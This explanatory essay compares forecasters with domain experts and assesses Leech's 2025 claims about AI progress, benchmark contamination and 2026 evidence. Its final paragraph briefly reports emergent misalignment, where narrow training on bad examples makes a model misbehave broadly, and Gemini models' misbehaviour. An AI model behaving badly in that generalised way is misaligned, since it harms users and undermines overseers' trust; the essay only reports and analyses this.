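The analysts who joined the market may also have been better forecasters than their colleagues. The psychologist David Mandel, in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019), noted that they were a small, self-selected part of the intelligence workforce. They may have been more comfortable with numbers than other analysts. The market could therefore overstate the accuracy of analysts in general, even if it understates the accuracy of experts answering questions in their own field.

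Mandel was responding to a 2018 study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner, who had compared the same market with ordinary intelligence reports. The reports rarely gave probabilities, so readers had to estimate them from the wording. Leech and Yagudin highlighted Mandel's finding that the reports' average Brier score ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 depending on the reader. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also estimated more accurate probabilities from the reports (a correlation of 0.98, though with only five readers). The study probably measured the readers' skill as well as the reports' accuracy.

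### Closer to a fair test

A fair test would give a crowd of forecasters and a crowd of experts the same questions and combine each crowd's answers in the same way. Leech and Yagudin found only one study that did this, an unpublished extension of work on disease forecasting by Sell and others (2021), in which the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. The study that Leech and Yagudin considered the best in their review also found that forecasters and health professionals performed similarly.

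Their Institute for Progress article, drawing on a talk by Hypermind, describes what appears to be the same extension, which covered 217 questions about infectious diseases. Experienced forecasters did 3% better than the expert average, but experts who were also experienced forecasters did best. Leech and Yagudin noted that the experts had all volunteered to forecast, so the results might understate the forecasters' advantage over typical experts.

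They also concluded that training experts in forecasting appears to make them better forecasters than both untrained experts and generalists. The disease study is weak support for this, because the experts with forecasting experience had chosen to acquire it and may have been better at forecasting to begin with. Only an experiment that assigned training at random could show whether the training itself improved their forecasts.

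Another supposed test, Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, found that specialists forecast little better in their own field than "dilettantes" did. The dilettantes in the main experiment were people with doctorates forecasting outside their own area, though Tetlock doesn't define the word until the last appendix. Readers often remember the book as showing that well-informed amateurs match experts, as Leech did until he checked. It doesn't show that people without expert training would have done as well, and undergraduates in the same research did far worse than the experts.

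Leech posted this finding in April 2022, but he and Yagudin still opened their March 2023 article by saying that some nonexperts match or beat experts. They gave Tetlock's "dilettantes" as an example without explaining who these people were.

Specialist knowledge may help more on some questions than others. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper, analyses forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

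### What Leech and Yagudin concluded in 2023

The 2023 article is somewhat more favourable to forecasters than the original review. Leech and Yagudin wrote that there was good reason to suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training in probabilistic forecasting. The comparisons they cite only weakly support a figure that high, since one found a 3% advantage and another found a 10% advantage that was not statistically significant. They mentioned that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, had beaten a panel of experts at predicting US COVID-19 cases and deaths. But they said that the research provided little evidence on whether top forecasters could beat the best experts.

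The evaluations include a clear failure by forecasters. US intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" in early December 2021 and later "very high", but Metaculus users did not put it above 50% until mid-February. On 18 February, days before the battle of Kyiv, forecasters gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city. Classified information probably helped the analysts, and one event cannot show whether forecasters or experts predict better in general.

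Their best argument for using forecasters is that a policymaker can identify the best ones from their public scores, whereas experts are usually known for their publications and institutions. The practical choice may then be between an excellent forecaster and an average expert, so the argument holds even if forecasters as a group are no more accurate than experts. Ruhl had made a similar point under the 2022 post, where he said that forecasting platforms were a promising way to identify the best experts more reliably than by looking for a PhD.

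Experts also provide explanations, which a probability lacks. The article quotes the superforecaster Michael Story, who recalled that Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to the British prime minister, found qualitative accounts of the pandemic more useful than forecasts. American officials seem to have had similar priorities. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals, and 56% cited a lack of interest in probability estimates as a reason intelligence reports had made so little use of crowd forecasts.

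### Does expertise matter more in machine learning?

In 2022 Leech and Yagudin suggested, with 40% confidence, that subject knowledge could be especially valuable in complex fields such as machine learning. If so, it might be better to look beyond generalists and recruit machine learning professionals keen on forecasting. They reasoned that predicting which abilities would emerge in larger models required understanding how the models worked. The guess is hard to score because "could" and "might" make it compatible with almost any result.

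In a tournament held the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to predict threats to humanity and related trends, which allows a rough comparison of the two groups. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

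The results were different for the four AI questions. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

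| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, but neither group did well. If the Olympiad question is scored as a simple yes or no, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

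These results fit Leech and Yagudin's guess, but they are weaker evidence than four wins out of four might suggest. AI progressed faster than either group expected, so anyone inclined to expect rapid progress would have done better on every question, whether or not they understood machine learning. The experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, which made them less accurate there. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and in AI that expectation happened to be right.

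The tournament also bears on the two claims that Leech and Yagudin were most sure of. Forecasters easily beat the public, as a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple models, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Even the participants' median forecast, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, did not beat the trend model. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such models. The result therefore doesn't refute the claim that forecasters beat simple models, but it makes 95% confidence look too high for a claim that covers all kinds of questions.

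### AI systems as forecasters

In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy on its forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. In a more recent Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters narrowly beat a team of the ten best bots, but Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the gap was far too small to rule out chance.

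## Leech's own statements about AI progress

In December 2025 Leech published *AI in 2025*, an essay introducing that year's edition of his AI safety review. The essay is mostly about what had already happened, and Leech describes its basis as "subjective impressions plus one new graph plus 300 links". He gives each of his blog posts a confidence score, but this is not the probability that any particular prediction in the post will come true.

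| Claim in the essay | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| AI became "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful" | Judgement of 2025 |
| Perhaps a quarter of apparent progress was real general improvement | Judgement of 2025, with low confidence |
| Human-level AI is "2-20 years off" | Report of other people's views |
| Nvidia's chips will not allow the next big jump in model size until late 2028 | Report of a forecast by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware |
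| Gains from AI doing AI research may "arrive on time next year" | Forecast for 2026, hedged with "maybe" |
| More reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) will help less than it did in 2025 | Forecast with no end date |

In its later wording, Leech's essay attributes the range of 2 to 20 years to "the famous ones with a book to talk", meaning well-known people with a financial interest in what they say. The earlier wording apparently attributed it to informed people in general. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Leech was confusing "all informed people" with people who mostly defer to industry leaders, who have strong incentives to hype. Leech called this fair and edited the sentence, adding that he was "not confident" himself. The essay doesn't give his own timeline.

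### The limited-generalisation thesis

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train it further, and in 2025 they relied heavily on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Leech thought developers chose this because the largest models were too expensive to run and because extra money spent on later training went about 30 times further.

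A model trained this way gets better at the kinds of problem it is trained on. It might also gain general skills that carry over to unfamiliar work, or it might improve at more tasks only because its developers keep adding new kinds of training problem. Leech thought the evidence from 2025 was consistent with the second possibility. Models had improved at things companies explicitly trained them for, such as coding, vision and benchmarks, but had not improved hugely at everything else. If the second possibility is right, test scores can rise much faster than usefulness, because a lot of real work does not resemble the training problems.

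Other explanations are also consistent with this pattern. One commenter suggested that a tool becomes useful only once its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so steady improvement can look like no progress until the tool reaches that point. Coding may have reached it first, with other skills close behind. Another commenter thought the essay dramatically understated how much programming had changed, and Leech replied that he already treated coding as an exception.

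Leech was more precise when a reader challenged him in the comments. He said he would claim "like <10% spillover" from tasks with a checkable answer to tasks without one, where 100% would mean that both improved equally. The reader guessed that practice helped the kind of task practiced 3 to 10 times as much as a more loosely defined kind, which would put spillover at roughly 10% to 33%, so the two estimates were closer than the argument suggested. But Leech pointed out that outsiders cannot measure the spillover because they do not know which tasks companies train on.

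A commenter cited Claude's improvement at Pokémon as an example of generalisation. Leech replied that he assumed companies trained for any benchmark people talked about, but that he would change his mind if Anthropic explicitly denied it. The commenter then quoted a statement on the game's video stream that Claude had never been trained to play Pokémon, and Leech accepted it.

### Was 2025 unusually fast?

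The essay gives arguments for and against unusually fast progress. In arguing against it, Leech divided the apparent gains into four parts: real general improvement, hidden test questions in the training data, tuning to benchmarks, and tuning to a few useful tasks. He thought it reasonable to give each a quarter. Tuning to useful tasks still helps anyone who needs those tasks done, so about half of the progress is real even by this sceptical estimate.

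He also doubted that companies could keep up the pace. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much computing power as the earlier model Llama 3 405B, but models with apparently smaller training runs and better later training had overtaken both. Leech quoted an estimate that a model learns 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour from reinforcement learning than from training on example answers. Some forecasters had also expected more from 2025. One commented that scores were below his predictions on three benchmarks, in line with them on one and above them on another.

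The arguments for fast progress begin with the three measures Leech distrusted least. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 39 benchmarks and weights them by difficulty, ADeLe rates models on 18 abilities, and the evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of software tasks a model can handle. By these measures, progress in 2025 was as fast as ever or faster. Leech was not convinced, because companies are under strong pressure to optimise for such measures, though he admitted that this did not yet apply to ADeLe, which few people knew about.

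Leech started using language models for real tasks in May 2025, and said an informal poll showing that others had done the same was worth more to him than any benchmark. This is a fragile basis for judging usefulness, since Leech himself concluded from a METR study of programmers that even skilled people are terrible at predicting how much AI helps them.

He suggested two ways to reconcile the evidence. Companies might have focused on automating AI research, partly with unreleased models, in which case most users would see little improvement outside coding. Or models might have become more uneven. The ADeLe data slightly support the second explanation. The spread between a model's abilities rose from 0.83 for GPT-4 to 0.89 for o3, and 11% of o3's abilities were worse than its predecessor's, whereas none had declined in the three earlier models he listed.

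### The soft contamination experiments

Leech helped to test part of the thesis in a 2026 paper, *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues). He proposed the research question, worked on the design and wrote the abstract. The paper examined whether models score well on benchmarks partly because their training data contain equivalents of the test questions. The team revised it in November and retitled it *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*.

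Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching strings of words. This misses "semantic duplicates", which have the same content in different words. For example, one test asks for a program that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a differently written program that does the same thing.

The researchers studied Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public. They searched all of its later training data and 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used software to find the passages closest in meaning to each test question and another language model to judge whether those passages were duplicates, then checked 190 of the judgements by hand. They found duplicates for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems.

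They then trained Olmo 3 on equivalents of half the questions in a benchmark and tested it on the other half. They also gave it a control test from a similar subject to see whether any improvement extended beyond the benchmark. The table shows accuracy before and after training, using whichever kind of equivalent gave the best result on the unseen half.

| Benchmark | Unseen half | Control test |
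|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning problems told as stories) | 66.0% to 87.9% | 28.3% to 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% to 36.8% | 50.1% to 50.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 46.4% to 53.6% | 55.3% to 67.0% |

The MuSR result fits the thesis best, with a gain of 22 percentage points that did not carry over to other detective stories. But Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their control tests are imperfect, and Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective-story control in a later experiment, so the flat score may only mean that the control was too hard. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates did not help, though exact copies raised the score on the unseen half to 43.4%. The MBPP result counts against the thesis, because training on one set of programming tasks also improved scores on a different set.

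Another experiment used a more realistic dose, training three small models on 10,000 examples each, of which 500 were equivalents of MuSR questions. On unseen questions, these models scored higher than versions trained on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5. Part of Olmo 3's advantage arose because the clean version's accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training.

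The researchers based the dose on the rate of duplicates they had found for MBPP. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows how much duplicates could inflate a score, not that they have inflated anyone's MuSR results. It also provides little evidence about how much of the largest models' progress is shallow. The paper warns against reading it as "debunking" AI and concludes that benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory.

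### Evidence from 2026

When Leech wrote his essay, the best models had just gone from 4% to 12% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's new model scored 98% and had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This is an enormous advance, but it fits either view of generalisation. Mathematics has checkable answers, so the thesis predicts the most progress there. Leech had also described AI's mathematical work in 2025 as new implications of existing facts and techniques, and said that this was probably true of most mathematics. By that definition, even solving a famous problem could be "in distribution", unless it needed a technique with no real precedent.

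GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to reconcile with the thesis. This benchmark, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, puts models in unfamiliar environments and measures how efficiently they learn what to do. The model scored 99.9%, and the foundation's Greg Kamradt called it a significant step forward in solving tasks in new environments. The thesis could still be true if OpenAI had trained the model on many similar environments, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

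METR's newer measurements are easier to reconcile with the thesis. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Leech's essay used a doubling time of seven months for this horizon. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) put it at four months on METR's original chart, and reported that an updated chart with much longer tasks still showed exponential improvement in some abilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) says these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long people take changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong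 by a factor of 2.3.

Models did much worse when METR's tasks required judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Leech's thesis predicts this gap, although a gap at one date does not show how much practice on checkable tasks helps with tasks that require judgement.

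The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% of the marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models tested, including newer versions of both, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two of the six were at the top of Epoch's benchmark index.

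These results support Leech's view that benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness. The results are weaker evidence about generalisation, because a model can perform worse than a professional and still be improving quickly.

The clearest evidence against the thesis would be a model with known training data that practised only checkable tasks but improved almost as much on unfamiliar work requiring judgement. Neither high scores in mathematics nor failures at office work can settle the question. The ARC-AGI-3 result makes the strongest version of the thesis, that gains barely carry over, harder to defend. A milder version, that AI is improving faster where answers are easy to check, still fits the evidence well.

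### How the forecasts turned out

Leech's forecast for 2026 responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and the leading company pulls further ahead. But by late 2025 the companies were close together, which Leech took as weak evidence that AI was not yet contributing enough to research. He noted Anthropic's large claims about its newest model and wrote that "maybe this will arrive on time next year".

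He was right if "this" means faster research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

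If "this" means one company pulling away, the public models suggest he was wrong. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's best model 166 on Epoch's index and Anthropic's 164. The word "maybe" would keep the forecast from being clearly wrong in either case, so Arb's scorers might well have called it ambiguous.

The forecast about reinforcement learning is also unresolved. Progress accelerated in 2026, but companies were also improving pretraining and using AI in their research, so the overall pace does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Like Leech's 2022 guess about machine learning expertise, the forecast has no test that would settle it.

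In the essay, Leech listed several open questions for the coming year and linked seven of them to markets on the prediction site Manifold, including one on whether training on checkable tasks helps with other tasks. These questions are easier to score than loose remarks because a market needs a rule for deciding the answer. But the market prices are the traders' probabilities, and Leech did not state his own in the essay.

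Leech had thought that "character training", which shapes a model's personality, was separate from alignment training and less important, but he was no longer sure. The remark follows a discussion of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many other ways. Leech considered this partly good news, because if bad traits go together, developers may be able to reverse them all together. He wondered whether the misbehaviour of Google's Gemini models was connected to their "self-esteem issues", but said he had not made this hypothesis precise.
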